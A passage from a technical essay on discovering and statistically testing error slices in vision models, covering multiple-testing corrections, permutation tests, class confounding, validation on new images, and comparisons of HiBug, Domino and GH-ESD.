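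A useful way to rank the remaining slices is by excess errors, the number that would disappear if the detector did as well on the slice as it does elsewhere. The detector misses 350 of the 1,000 people in dark clothing at night. At the 5% miss rate it has elsewhere, it would miss 50, so the excess is 300. The blurred slice of 100 people has a much higher miss rate but an excess of only about 55. The ranking should also account for severity, which no formula can supply. For example, missing a child in the road is worse than missing an adult on the far pavement.

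Agreement among a model's wrong answers can also help separate real problems from noise. Konforti and colleagues rank their clusters partly by how consistently the model gives the same wrong answer within each, with a penalty for very small clusters. The same check works on tagged slices. If a classifier labels most of its misclassified white teddy bears as polar bears, the errors probably share a single cause, whereas a wide scatter of wrong answers is more likely to be noise.

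The other clue is whether different models fail on the same slices. Chen and colleagues compared the worst 10% of slices across models and found an average overlap of 86% among four object detectors but only 31% among three bear classifiers. They infer that the detectors' failures come mostly from the difficulty of the task and the classifiers' from their training data. Mistakes in the shared tags or labels could also produce an overlap, so an engineer should look at a slice's images before deciding that it is too hard for any model.

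## Testing whether a slice is worse than chance would make it

Even if no attribute affected the pedestrian detector, it would miss more than 8% of the people in some slices by chance, and its miss rate would vary most among the smallest slices. A search through 109,620 combinations is bound to turn up many slices that look bad only by chance, so the engineer needs a way to tell them from slices on which the detector is really weak.

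### What a bare threshold lets through

If no attribute mattered, roughly half of all slices would still fall below the overall accuracy, which is HiBug's threshold. HiBug2's 20-point margin and ten-image minimum are stricter, but a small slice can still fall that far short by chance. Chen and colleagues report a test accuracy of 78% for their ResNet18 bear classifier. At that accuracy, HiBug2 flags a slice below 58%, which for ten images means five or fewer correct. A ten-image slice with no real weakness does that badly 4.8% of the time, so 10,000 of them would produce about 480 false alarms. The chance drops to 0.7% for slices of 30 images and to a few in a million for slices of 100.

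Working out how many of HiBug2's 1,086 error slices for this classifier are false alarms would require knowing how many slices the program examined and how many images each one contained.

Data-first methods use fixed margins too. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for example, requires the average loss on a slice to exceed the overall average by a set amount. SliceLine's penalty on small slices excludes many that look bad only by chance, but as *AutoSlicer* points out, its results have no measure of uncertainty.

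### Testing one slice

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, which here is that the detector is no worse on the slice than elsewhere. The *p-value* is the chance of getting a result at least as bad as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

Suppose the test set has 40 pedestrians with open umbrellas, and the detector misses eight of them, or 20%. If umbrellas made no difference, each of the 40 would have an 8% chance of being missed, and the number missed would follow a binomial distribution. The p-value is the chance of eight or more misses:

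p = Σ C(40, k) × 0.08ᵏ × 0.92⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 40, = 0.013

This *exact binomial test* treats the overall 8% as a known constant. For a small slice that does no harm, but a large slice makes up much of the overall rate, so it is better to compare it with the rest of the data. The *two-proportion test* does this by computing

z = (e(S) − e(R)) / √( e(D) × (1 − e(D)) × (1/|S| + 1/|R|) )

where R is every image outside the slice. The denominator is the typical size of a chance gap between two groups of these sizes. By luck alone, z exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time and 2.33 about 1% of the time.

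Suppose 3,000 pedestrians carry bags, and the detector misses 9.0% of them and 7.6% of everyone else. Then z is 2.4 and the p-value is 0.008. That is lower than the p-value for umbrellas, even though the gap is 1.4 points instead of 12, because a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, warns against relying on the p-value alone, since a tiny effect can have a very small p-value in a large sample. But a large effect in a small sample is dubious without a small p-value.

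*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* therefore has Slice Finder apply two criteria, a significance test and a minimum *effect size*:

φ = √2 × (e(S) − e(R)) / √(σ²(S) + σ²(R))

Here σ² is the variance of the errors, which for right-or-wrong outcomes is e × (1 − e). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. (Slice Finder itself works with losses instead of right-or-wrong outcomes, and so uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances.) These are the results for three slices:

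| Slice | Pedestrians | Missed in the slice | Missed elsewhere | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing, night | 1,000 | 35% | 5.0% | practically 0 | 0.81 |
| Carrying a bag | 3,000 | 9.0% | 7.6% | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Open umbrella | 40 | 20% | 8.0% | 0.013 | 0.35 |

An engineer can also build the margin into the null hypothesis. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) tests whether a group's gap exceeds five percentage points rather than zero, and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also tests against a tolerance. If the bag slice's gap stayed at 1.4 points, such a test would not flag it no matter how many pedestrians the engineer added. Most engineers will probably find this easier to explain than an effect size, because the margin is in units they already use.

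All these tests assume that the errors are independent, but pedestrians in one photo share the same light, blur and often the same crowd. If all eight missed umbrellas were in a single rainy street scene, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. Frames from the same stretch of video cause the same problem. The engineer should at least count how many different photos and drives the errors come from.

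### Testing thousands of slices

A cut-off of 0.05 gives each harmless slice a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%, as *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) points out.

*AutoSlicer* examined 63,861 candidate slices of census data and kept those with p-values below 0.01, and its description mentions no correction for the number of tests. Chance alone could produce several hundred p-values that low, and the program reported 303 slices, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because it drops any slice that lies inside another significant one. It also allowed slices of a single example, and it estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data and seeing how much the result varies. If a model gets all three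 examples in a slice wrong, the slice's error rate is 100% in every new sample that includes any of them, so bootstrapping makes that rate look almost certain even though it comes from only three examples.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 90 values, 0.05 becomes 0.00056, and neither the bag slice nor the umbrella slice passes. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, however much the slices overlap. When slices overlap heavily, the correction is stricter than necessary because it counts near-duplicates such as "blurred" and "not sharp" as separate tests.

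An engineer who plans to look at every flagged slice may accept a few false alarms in exchange for finding more real weaknesses. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms. She sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which

p(i) ≤ q × i/m

and flags every slice up to that rank, where q is the false discovery rate she will accept. Here are invented results for the six smallest p-values among 90, with q at 10%:

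| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged by Benjamini–Hochberg | Flagged by Bonferroni at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0011 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0022 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0033 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.0046 | 0.0044 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 | no | no |

The fourth slice is just over its limit but still qualifies because the fifth is under its limit. If no slice is really bad, every flag is a false alarm, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of flagging any slice at all. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes the procedure as widely adopted for flagging groups of people that a model treats worse.

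Overlap between slices complicates the guarantee. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) explains that the guarantee still holds under a form of positive dependence, where results tend to rise and fall together. Slices that share images usually behave this way, and Cherian and Candès show that the guarantee holds for right-or-wrong outcomes in overlapping groups when samples are large. But results for different values of one attribute can move in opposite directions. If the night photos look bad by luck, the day photos look good when each group is compared with the rest.

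The *Benjamini–Yekutieli* version is valid under any kind of dependence between the tests. *False Discovery Rate Computation* (2020) gives its formula, which divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. That makes the limits about five times as strict for 90 tests and 12 times as strict for 109,620.

Overlap also makes the false discovery rate harder to interpret. Suppose a program flags 1,000 triples, of which 900 contain "dark clothing, night" and 100 are unrelated flukes. The share of false alarms is the promised 10%, but the 900 triples all reflect one real problem, while the 100 flukes could suggest perhaps dozens of problems that don't exist. Testing each triple against the rest of each of its parent slices, instead of using the last section's fixed five-point margin, would remove most of the 900.

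### Testing slices in sequence

Slice Finder uses a sequential rule called *α-investing*. The investigator starts with a budget, such as 0.05, and stakes some of it on each slice in turn. If the slice's p-value is below the cut-off set by the stake, the budget grows. Otherwise, the investigator loses the stake. The rule limits the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of flagged slices, which is close to the false discovery rate.

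The order matters because early successes add to the budget for later tests. Slice Finder starts with the slices that have the fewest values, then prefers larger slices and larger effects. It uses the whole budget on each test, on the assumption that most real problems come early, so taken literally, the search ends after one failure.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* reports that α-investing was slightly more accurate than the other two corrections on census data. The main advantage of α-investing is that it doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance, which suits an engineer who thinks of new hypotheses as she goes. If she already has a finished table of tags, she can count the tests, and Benjamini–Hochberg is simpler.

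Slice Finder discards slices with small observed effects and then tests the rest on the same data, a weakness that a better correction can't fix. In the bear example, a filter that kept only ten-image slices below 58% accuracy would leave about 480 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Each would have a p-value of 0.048 or less because the filter selected it for its errors, so a test with a cut-off of 0.05 would flag all 480 as significant. The number of tests has to include every slice whose error rate the program checked. Discarding slices for their size is safe, because size doesn't depend on the errors.

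### How many images a slice needs

*Power* is the chance that a test flags a slice that really is bad. To detect a rise in the error rate from e₀ to e₁, a slice needs about

n = [ (z_α × √(e₀(1 − e₀)) + z_β × √(e₁(1 − e₁))) / (e₁ − e₀) ]²

images, where z_α is the value of z at the cut-off and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. Suppose a model's usual error rate is 10% and the engineer wants to detect slices with 20%. With 90 tests and Bonferroni, z_α is 3.26, so n = [(3.26 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or about 173. The last column below assumes 30 unrelated attributes with three equally common values each:

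| Slices tested | Cut-off | Images needed in the slice | Images needed in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 value, chosen in advance | 0.05 | 69 | 207 |
| 90 values | 0.00056 | 173 | 519 |
| 3,915 pairs | 0.000013 | 256 | 2,304 |
| 109,620 triples | 0.00000046 | 327 | 8,829 |

Increasing the number of tests from 90 to 109,620 less than doubles the number of images required in each slice. The test set must be 17 times as large mainly because each triple contains only one image in 27.

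A longer attribute list therefore requires few extra images per slice if the engineer corrects for its length. Ten more attributes would raise the number of triples to 266,760, but the images needed per slice would rise only from 327 to 346. Under a bare threshold, the same ten attributes would more than double the number of false alarms. Testing deep combinations and rare values takes many more images than adding attributes does. Wrong tags also increase the number of images needed, because they shrink the gap. If they reduce the ten-point gap to 5.8 points, testing a single value among 90 takes about 490 images instead of 173.

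HiBug2's minimum of ten images is far too low for a search of this size. With a 22% error rate and 109,620 tests, a ten-image slice passes the Bonferroni correction only if the model gets all ten images wrong. A higher minimum would remove slices that would almost never pass and reduce the number of tests.

The engineer can also divide the 5% unevenly. If she reserves half for the 90 single values and half for the triples, a single value needs about 188 images, instead of the 327 it would need with one cut-off for all single values and triples. She could set aside another share for a few hazards she names before looking at the errors, such as children in the road.

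### Testing for a trend

Zhang and colleagues object to thresholds because tags can be wrong and because error rates vary so much between patterns that no single margin suits them all. GH-ESD's trend test instead checks whether errors become more common as the matching score rises.

The program keeps the objects whose matching score for a hypothesis is above 0.5 and sorts them by score. It slides a window along the list, ignoring any window with fewer than about five objects, and fits a straight line to score and error within each window. The test statistic is the steepest slope in any window:

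Trend(h) = max over windows w of slope(w)

The hypothesis passes if the slope of the error rate against the score exceeds 0.2. At a slope of 0.2, the error rate would rise by ten percentage points between a score of 0.5 and a score of 1. In the paper's examples, "suitcases that will not close" passed, while "very distant cars" failed because its errors showed no consistent trend.

The 3.7% average gain they report over error-rate thresholds is in F1, which combines precision and recall. The trend test was also less sensitive to the choice of cut-off. They also tried a version based on Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity rises with another, from −1 to 1. This version required a correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. Its F1 was 0.78, against 0.77 for the slope, a difference too small to favour either. The Spearman version also remained stable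 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

A trend is useful evidence when a property comes in degrees, such as how much of a person is hidden, but less useful when the property is all-or-nothing. If every night photo scores about 0.98 for "taken at night", the detector can do badly on all of them without showing a trend, but comparing error rates would reveal the problem.

### Whether the steepest slope can be trusted

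Among many hypotheses, the steepest slope will be steep even if the errors are random. Suppose 100 objects have scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the detector fails on a random 10% of them. If a single window covers all 100, chance alone gives the slope a standard deviation of about 0.21, so about one in six hypotheses unrelated to the errors will have a slope above 0.2.

The problem is much worse with narrow windows. If a window holds five neighbouring objects and the detector fails only on the one with the highest score, the slope is 40, or 200 times the cut-off. A sliding window would find this pattern around almost any isolated error. Zhang and colleagues report trends of 1.32 and 0.84 for one hypothesis about partly hidden faces, so their windows were probably much wider. But the fixed cut-off doesn't adjust for the width or number of windows.

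Their benchmark substitutes correct answers outside the known slices, which removes most of the random errors that would produce false trends. We can therefore infer little from the 3.7% gain about how many false alarms the test would raise on a detector's real output.

Cherian and Candès deal with a similar problem by taking the largest gap over many groups and using the bootstrap to estimate how large it would be by chance. They give small groups less weight, because otherwise the gaps in the smallest groups vary so much that they dominate the maximum. In one example, they checked a prediction method, meant to be right 90% of the time, on 1,275 overlapping intervals of an input. They could say with 95% confidence that its accuracy was at least 80.2% on every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2. The guarantee was weaker for the shorter intervals because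 they contained less data.

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) faces the small-group problem when looking for attributes tied to a class in training data. A single image with snow is enough to make "snow" look associated with its class. The method therefore chooses the attribute that gives the most information about the class, which rules out most rare attributes. However, some attribute will score highest even if the dataset has no real bias, so the top score also needs to be compared with chance.

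### A permutation test

A *permutation test* would supply the missing comparison for GH-ESD. The engineer keeps the objects' scores and windows as they are, but shuffles the right and wrong outcomes among the objects. This breaks any link between score and error while preserving the number of errors. She then recalculates the steepest slope and repeats the process many times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a slope at least as steep as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

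If 30 of 1,000 shuffles match or beat the real slope, p is 31/1,001, or 0.031. The p-value accounts for the search over windows because every shuffle goes through the same search. The same would be true for the rank correlation if the program tried several window sizes and kept the best result. With a Bonferroni correction, each of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses would need at least 2,039 shuffles, because fewer could not give a p-value as low as 0.05/102.

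The same idea works for a whole table of tags. The engineer shuffles the column of errors, leaves the tags alone, reruns the search, and records the largest z among all the slices. After 1,000 shuffles, she flags the slices in the unshuffled data whose z exceeds the largest z in 95% of the shuffles. Hemerik covers this as the *maxT method*. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of any false alarm, but it loses less statistical power when slices overlap, because the z values of near-duplicates rise and fall together in the shuffles. She should use z instead of the raw error rate, since tiny slices would otherwise set the cut-off. The shuffles take little compute because the images in each slice don't change.

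If several objects come from one photo, she should keep their outcomes together, for example by shuffling whole photos with similar numbers of objects. A permutation test also doesn't show why score and error are linked. If blur raises both, the link is real and will pass the test.

### Hard classes and hard attributes

An attribute can look harmful merely because it is common in a difficult class. Suppose a classifier gets 40% of sloth bears wrong and 10% of other bears, wherever they are, but most of the sloth bears are in forests:

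| | Wrong in forests | Wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth bears | 60 of 150 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Other bears | 25 of 250 (10%) | 55 of 550 (10%) |
| All bears | 85 of 400 (21%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |

A two-proportion test on the bottom row gives a p-value of about 0.0001. The gap is real, but forests don't make either kind of bear harder to recognise, so an engineer who collected more forest photos of other bears would waste her money. No correction for multiple tests would prevent this mistake.

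Comparing images within each true class fixes this. If forests made no difference, the classifier should misclassify 40% of the 150 sloth bears in forests and 10% of the 250 other bears there. That makes 85 errors in total, exactly the number observed. The *Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test* turns the difference between the observed and expected totals into a p-value. A permutation test can do the same by shuffling errors only within each class.

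Combining the classes can hide the effect of an attribute that increases errors in one class and reduces them in another. The lipstick classifier from the first section is wrong about women without lipstick and men with it, so gender has opposite effects in the two classes. To see such effects, the engineer has to test each class separately, which means more tests on smaller slices.

Cherian and Candès do this with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They look only at people who did not reoffend and test how often the program labelled them high-risk in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flag groups whose rate is more than five percentage points above average, and hold the false discovery rate at 10%.

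### Searching on one half and confirming on the other

The most reliable protection is to search for slices in one part of the data and test them in another. The engineer can search the first part freely, because only the slices she carries over to the second count as tests. If she carries over ten, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.005, and she needs about 123 images per slice in the second part to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, compared with 327 for the search through all the triples.

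Fresh data also give a fairer estimate of the error rate. Each of the 480 false alarms in the bear example has an observed error rate of at least 50%, though the true rate is 22%. On new images, their average error rate would fall to about 22%. Real error slices also usually look somewhat worse in the search data than they are, because they too were selected for their high observed error rates.

The engineer should split the data by drive or location instead of by pedestrian. Otherwise, the same rainy street could end up in both parts, and the second part would not independently test a pattern found in the first.

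The drawback is that each part has fewer images, which affects rare slices most. Suppose the second part contains 40 pedestrians with umbrellas, and the detector's true miss rate on them is 20%. The slice would need at least nine misses to pass the test at 0.005, which would happen only about 41% of the time. So if the slice doesn't pass, the engineer can't conclude that the detector works well on pedestrians with umbrellas. If missing one would be dangerous, the engineer needs more photos of them.

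## Checking a slice on new images and using it for repair

The engineer can use new photos to measure how badly the detector does on a slice, and she can also add new photos to the training set to improve the detector. She needs separate photos for each, because a detector's score on photos it has trained on is a poor guide to how it will do on others.

### How much of a gap is luck

Slices chosen for their high observed error rates usually look worse than they are, because part of the gap is luck. As a rough guide, the share of the gap that will survive on new images is

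share = V / (V + e(1 − e)/n)

where V is the variance of the true error rates across slices, e the overall error rate, and n the number of images in the slice. Suppose the overall error rate is 20% and the true slice errors have a standard deviation of five points, so that V is 0.0025. For a slice of 30 images, the share is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0053), or 32%. If such a slice looks 20 points worse than average, it is probably only about six points worse. For a slice of 300 images, the share is 82%, and the same gap would shrink to about 16 points.

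To measure the real gap, the engineer tags new images with the same vision-language model and the same list, picks out those with the slice's values, and computes the error rate on them.

In HiBug, Chen and colleagues ran this check on images from outside the training and validation sets. They took every slice whose validation accuracy was at least 20 points below the model's overall accuracy:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on new images from these slices | Gap on new images | Gap as a share of 20 points |
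|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 0.907 | 0.804 | 10.3 points | 52% |
| Retail products | 0.778 | 0.539 | 23.9 points | 120% |
| ImageNet10 (ten everyday classes) | 0.873 | 0.774 | 9.9 points | 50% |

Twenty points was the minimum gap, so the average gap on the validation images was probably larger, and the last column overstates how much of it remained on new images. For lipstick and ImageNet10, at most about half of the gap remained. For retail products, the share depends on the average validation gap, and would be 80% if that gap was 30 points. The real differences between slices were probably larger for retail products, which would make luck less important. In all three tasks, slices that were further from the overall accuracy on the validation set were also further from it on new images, so the validation gaps helped rank the slices even where they didn't predict the size of the gap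 on new images.

*PRIME* reports less shrinkage, perhaps because it excludes small groups. Its 132 slices of animal photos each had at least 30 images and an accuracy at least 30 points below their class's. On unseen images, about 86% of the slices were still at least 25 points below their class. In a test on CelebA with at least 50 images per slice, about 79% were still at least 20 points below.

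Testing a slice on new images doesn't correct for wrong tags. If the tagging model marks blurred pedestrians as blending into the background, it will do so in the new photos too, and the slice will look just as bad. A repeated result confirms that the detector does badly on images with this tag, but a person still has to check that the tag describes those images correctly.

To test 180 descriptions of suspected failures, Johnson and colleagues ranked images by how well CLIP matched them to each description, went through the best matches by hand, and kept up to 40 that fitted. They then compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical images of the same class. This takes little enough work to do for every slice that might lead to spending. However, an error rate near 50% measured on 40 images is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and CLIP's best matches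 probably show the property more plainly than most images that have it.

A mistake at this stage can be expensive. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that wrongly believes its detector misses stop signs in snow. The company might unnecessarily send cars to film in snowy regions, and retraining on the footage might make the detector worse elsewhere.

### Rare cases and learned correlations

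HiBug distinguishes two causes of a weak slice because repairing each one takes different images. One is the rare case, where the training set has few similar images. For ImageNet10, the rare cases included photos with snow, a bridge or the inside of a house in the background. The obvious remedy is to collect more photos like these.

The other is a learned correlation, which Chen and colleagues call a *spurious correlation*. HiBug reports one when the link between a value and the model's answers is stronger than a chosen threshold, as it was between the value "female" and the answer "lipstick".

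To weaken the link between women and lipstick, the engineer should add photos of women without lipstick and men with it. Suppose the training set has 10,000 women, of whom 9,000 wear lipstick. If she adds 1,000 women at random, about 900 of them will wear lipstick and the share will stay at about 90%. If she adds 1,000 women without lipstick, the share will fall to about 82%.

The two causes overlap more than HiBug's definitions suggest. Women are common in this training set, but women without lipstick are rare, and they are the ones the classifier gets wrong. Counting training images by value and true label together, instead of by value alone, would reveal both kinds of shortage.

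Some weak slices fit neither description. If the training set has plenty of distant pedestrians and the detector still misses them, a sharper camera may help more than additional photos.

The labels can also be wrong. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. One of them checked 100 of its apparent failures on questions that a program had generated from existing image labels. Of these, 45 were clearly the model's mistakes, 37 had a wrong stored answer, and 18 were ambiguous. Searching for failures concentrates bad labels, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. The share will differ in other datasets, but an engineer should check the labels in a slice before she trains on more images like it. When Qi and Wang trained the model on failures they hadn't checked, its accuracy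 on an ordinary sample of questions fell from 87.4% to 80.8%.

### Choosing new training images

In HiBug's repair method, the vision-language model first tags a pool of unlabelled images. The program ranks the slices by their error rate on the validation set and works down the list until it has covered 90% of the validation failures. It divides the labelling budget among these slices in proportion to their failures, and within each slice it picks the images on which the tested model is least confident. People then label the chosen images and retrain the tested model on the old and new images together.

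Chen and colleagues compared this with random selection and with coreset selection, which picks a varied set of images to represent the pool. These are the error rates on the test set:

| Task | New images | Before | Random | Coreset | HiBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick, trained from scratch | 8,000 | 9.3% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Lipstick, pretrained model | 8,000 | 9.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
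| Retail products | 500 | 22.2% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet10 | 1,000 | 12.7% | 10.8% | 10.3% | 9.8% |

HiBug did best in every row, but much of the improvement came from having more images of any kind. For retail products, random selection alone gained 12.6 of the 16.2 points. For ImageNet10, HiBug beat coreset selection by about ten images in a test set of 2,000.

It is also unclear how much the slices contributed, because choosing images on which the model has low confidence is a well-known way to improve it without any slices. A comparison with the least confident images in the whole pool would have shown how much they added. Low confidence is a poor way to find errors caused by learned correlations. A classifier that relies on gender may be very confident that a woman without lipstick is wearing it, and the program would then choose her photo last.

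HiBug can also turn the attribute values that define weak slices into prompts for an image generator. For ImageNet10, the classifier got 37.2% of 1,000 such images wrong, compared with 16.5% of images generated from the class name alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some images may not show the right object, which may explain some of the extra errors. Still, training on 10,000 HiBug images reduced the error rate on real photos to 8.0%, compared with 8.8% for the class-name images. With 1,000 images of each kind, the rates were almost the same, at 10.7% and 10.9%.

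In HiBug2, Chen and colleagues gave HiBug and HiBug2 the same selection rule, which takes images from the worst slices first, so the comparison depends mainly on the attributes and tags. The scores are accuracy for classifying bears and average precision for the other two tasks, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Before | Random | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
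| Pose estimation | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Object detection | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

The detection result is the most persuasive, since 500 chosen images helped and 500 random ones barely did. The bear result is much weaker. Its test set has only 250 images, so HiBug2's lead over HiBug is less than two images and its lead over random selection is five or six. Averaging over five runs reduces the effect of luck in training, but not the effect of having so few test images.

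### Giving a slice more weight

An engineer who can't collect new photos can give some of her existing ones more weight in training. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a bicycle detector and a slice found by GH-ESD, "bicycle partially occluded by a person". They scored the bicycles in the 3,252 training images that contained any, and assigned an image to the slice if its highest score was at least 0.9. They then trained with GroupDRO, a method that divides the data into groups and gradually gives more weight to those with a high loss. They grouped the data by object type and by whether the image belonged to the slice.

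Before repair, the detector had a mean average precision of 27.2 and an average recall of 39.3 on bicycles. Ordinary training raised these to 28.6 and 41.1, while training on the same images with the slice-based weights raised them to 33.6 and 47.1.

This is a large gain, but the two training runs differed in more than their use of the slice. The slice-based run used a learning rate of 0.00005, five times that of the ordinary run, so the detector changed more at each step. The adaptive weighting can hardly explain the gain. At each step, the program multiplies a group's weight by exp(0.00001 × loss), and ten passes through the images in batches of 16 take about 2,030 steps. Even if one group's loss were higher than another's by 1 throughout, its weight would end up only about 2% higher.

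The weights therefore stayed almost equal, but equal weights still make a small group count as much as a large one. The gain could come from this extra emphasis on half-hidden bicycles, from the rebalancing of object types, or from the higher learning rate. Running both methods at the same learning rate, and again with images assigned to the slice at random, would separate these explanations. The scores also cover all bicycles, so they don't measure how much the detector improved on the half-hidden ones.

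Zhang and colleagues also repaired image classifiers by retraining only the final layer on the images that best and least matched the discovered slices. They then measured accuracy on the group the classifier got wrong most often, such as waterbirds on land. On Waterbirds, retraining with GH-ESD's slices gave 90.4% and with Domino's 89.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The choice of slices did matter on CelebA, where GH-ESD's gave 88.2% and Domino's 82.7%.

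### Weak slices that the validation set lacks

A search can't measure the model's performance on a slice that has no images. HiBug2 therefore predicts further weak slices in two ways. The first takes a known error slice and swaps one value for the most similar value of the same attribute, as measured by CLIP's text embeddings. For example, "dark clothing, night, umbrella" might become "dark clothing, dusk, umbrella". The second prompts GPT with the list of attributes and values, along with some examples, to predict which combinations are likely to cause errors. This second method uses no information about the tested model.

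Chen and colleagues predicted 20 slices for each class with each method and measured how far performance fell below the overall level, apparently as a percentage of that level:

| Method | Classifying bears | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping a value | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
| Asking GPT | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

Swapping one value in a three-value slice keeps the other two, so if those two caused the problem, the new slice will usually be weak as well. This makes swapping a limited form of prediction. Many of HiBug2's attributes are also yes-or-no questions, for which the only alternative is the opposite answer. GPT's guesses are more impressive because they start from no known errors, although some may describe images that any model would find hard. An engineer could use either list to decide which photos to look for, then test the model on them before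 starting a repair.

### What a repair reveals about the cause

If the detector improves after training on photos of people with umbrellas, the umbrellas were not necessarily the problem. The same photos also contain rain, wet roads, hoods and poor light, so the same training could have helped just as much if the detector's trouble was with rain.

A wrongly named slice can still be useful for choosing images. If the tagging model confuses two properties in the validation set, it will usually confuse them in the pool too, and so select more of the images that would help repair the tested model. The wrong name does harm when a person acts on it, for example by asking a photographer for photos of umbrellas on dry days.

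The gain may also have little to do with the slice. Qi and Wang trained their model on 12,000 pairs of questions that it had failed and, separately, on 12,000 random pairs. Three other models checked the answers in both sets. On new pairs that the original model had failed, accuracy was 82.8% after training on failures and 73.4% after training on random pairs. On 747 pairs drawn without regard to failure, accuracy rose from 87.4% before training to 92.4% and 92.0% respectively, so targeting the failures made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

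Testing a repaired model only on past failures can also miss new errors. The model trained on failures repaired 88.9% of the failed pairs that involved negation, such as "is there no toaster?", but its accuracy on ordinary pairs of this kind fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. A collection of past failures contains few of the cases that the model used to get right, so it can't show that the model now gets them wrong. Some failures also disappear without repair. When Qi and Wang changed the instruction slightly, the original model got 10% of its failed pairs right.

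The engineer should therefore test the repaired detector on new photos without umbrellas and on all the new photos with them, including those like the ones it used to get right. To learn about the cause, she can train three copies of the detector on equal numbers of extra photos. One copy gets random street scenes, one gets rain without umbrellas, and one gets umbrellas in dry weather. If only the third copy improves on umbrellas in the rain, the umbrella itself is probably part of the problem. Training results vary, so she should repeat each run a few times.

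Editing the photos is a more direct test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a program that changes one property of an image with a text-guided editor and compares the classifier's confidence before and after. If a detector finds the person in a rainy photo once the umbrella is removed, rain alone can't explain the miss. The engineer still has to look at the edited photos, because removing the umbrella may also uncover a face or brighten the scene.

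## How the two approaches compare when measured

An engineer choosing between a hypothesis-first and a data-first method would want both tested on the same model with the same known weaknesses. Several teams have run such tests, but most were also presenting their own method, and scoring choices often determined which method did better.

### Naming a planted flaw

Eyuboglu and colleagues built dcbench, a collection of test problems, to evaluate Domino. Each problem contains a classifier with a deliberate flaw, its predictions on a validation set, the correct labels and the name of the flaw. In 880 problems the classifier relies on a correlation, such as using gender to detect necklaces. In another 118, its training data included very few examples of one type, such as carriages for a vehicle classifier.

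Chen and colleagues ran HiBug on the 457 correlation problems in which the correlation was above 0.7. HiBug identified the exact value, or a dictionary synonym, in 72.6% of them. It identified the right attribute in 84.9%, a looser test that counts "female" as a hit for "male". For the rare-case problems, they dropped 19 in which the rare case wasn't a type of the class, such as "menu" for "food". HiBug identified the rare case in 66 of the other 99 (66.6%), or 80 (80.8%) if a narrower term counts, such as "latte" for "coffee".

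The HiBug paper cites a Precision@10 of 50% for Domino on the correlation problems and a correct description 41% of the time. It suggests multiplying the two figures to get the chance that Domino gives a user correct feedback, about 20%. That is far below HiBug's 72.6%, but the product isn't a probability, because Precision@10 is an average share of images, not a share of problems solved.

Suppose Domino finds a perfect cluster in five problems out of ten and nothing in the other five, so its average Precision@10 is 50%. If it describes four of the five good clusters correctly and none of the bad ones, 40% of its descriptions are correct, and a user gets correct feedback in 40% of the problems. Multiplying the two percentages would give 20%, which is too low. Multiplying would make sense only if each cluster were either perfect or useless and good clusters were no more likely than bad ones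 to get good descriptions. Those conditions are unlikely to both hold, because Domino computes the description from the images in the cluster.

Comparing Domino's 41% with HiBug's 72.6% would be fairer, since both measure naming. HiBug is still ahead, but its problems may have been easier. Its 457 problems are the half with the strongest correlations, and Eyuboglu and colleagues say that discovery methods need to handle weak slices better. If Domino's 41% covers all 880 problems, and HiBug would have failed on every problem that Chen and colleagues left out, HiBug's share would fall to 332 out of 880, or 38%, slightly below Domino's. HiBug would probably have solved some of the omitted problems, so I expect it to name planted correlations more often than Domino, though nobody has measured how much more often.

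Chen and colleagues also don't count the attributes that HiBug flagged wrongly, so this test doesn't penalize HiBug for flagging a long list.

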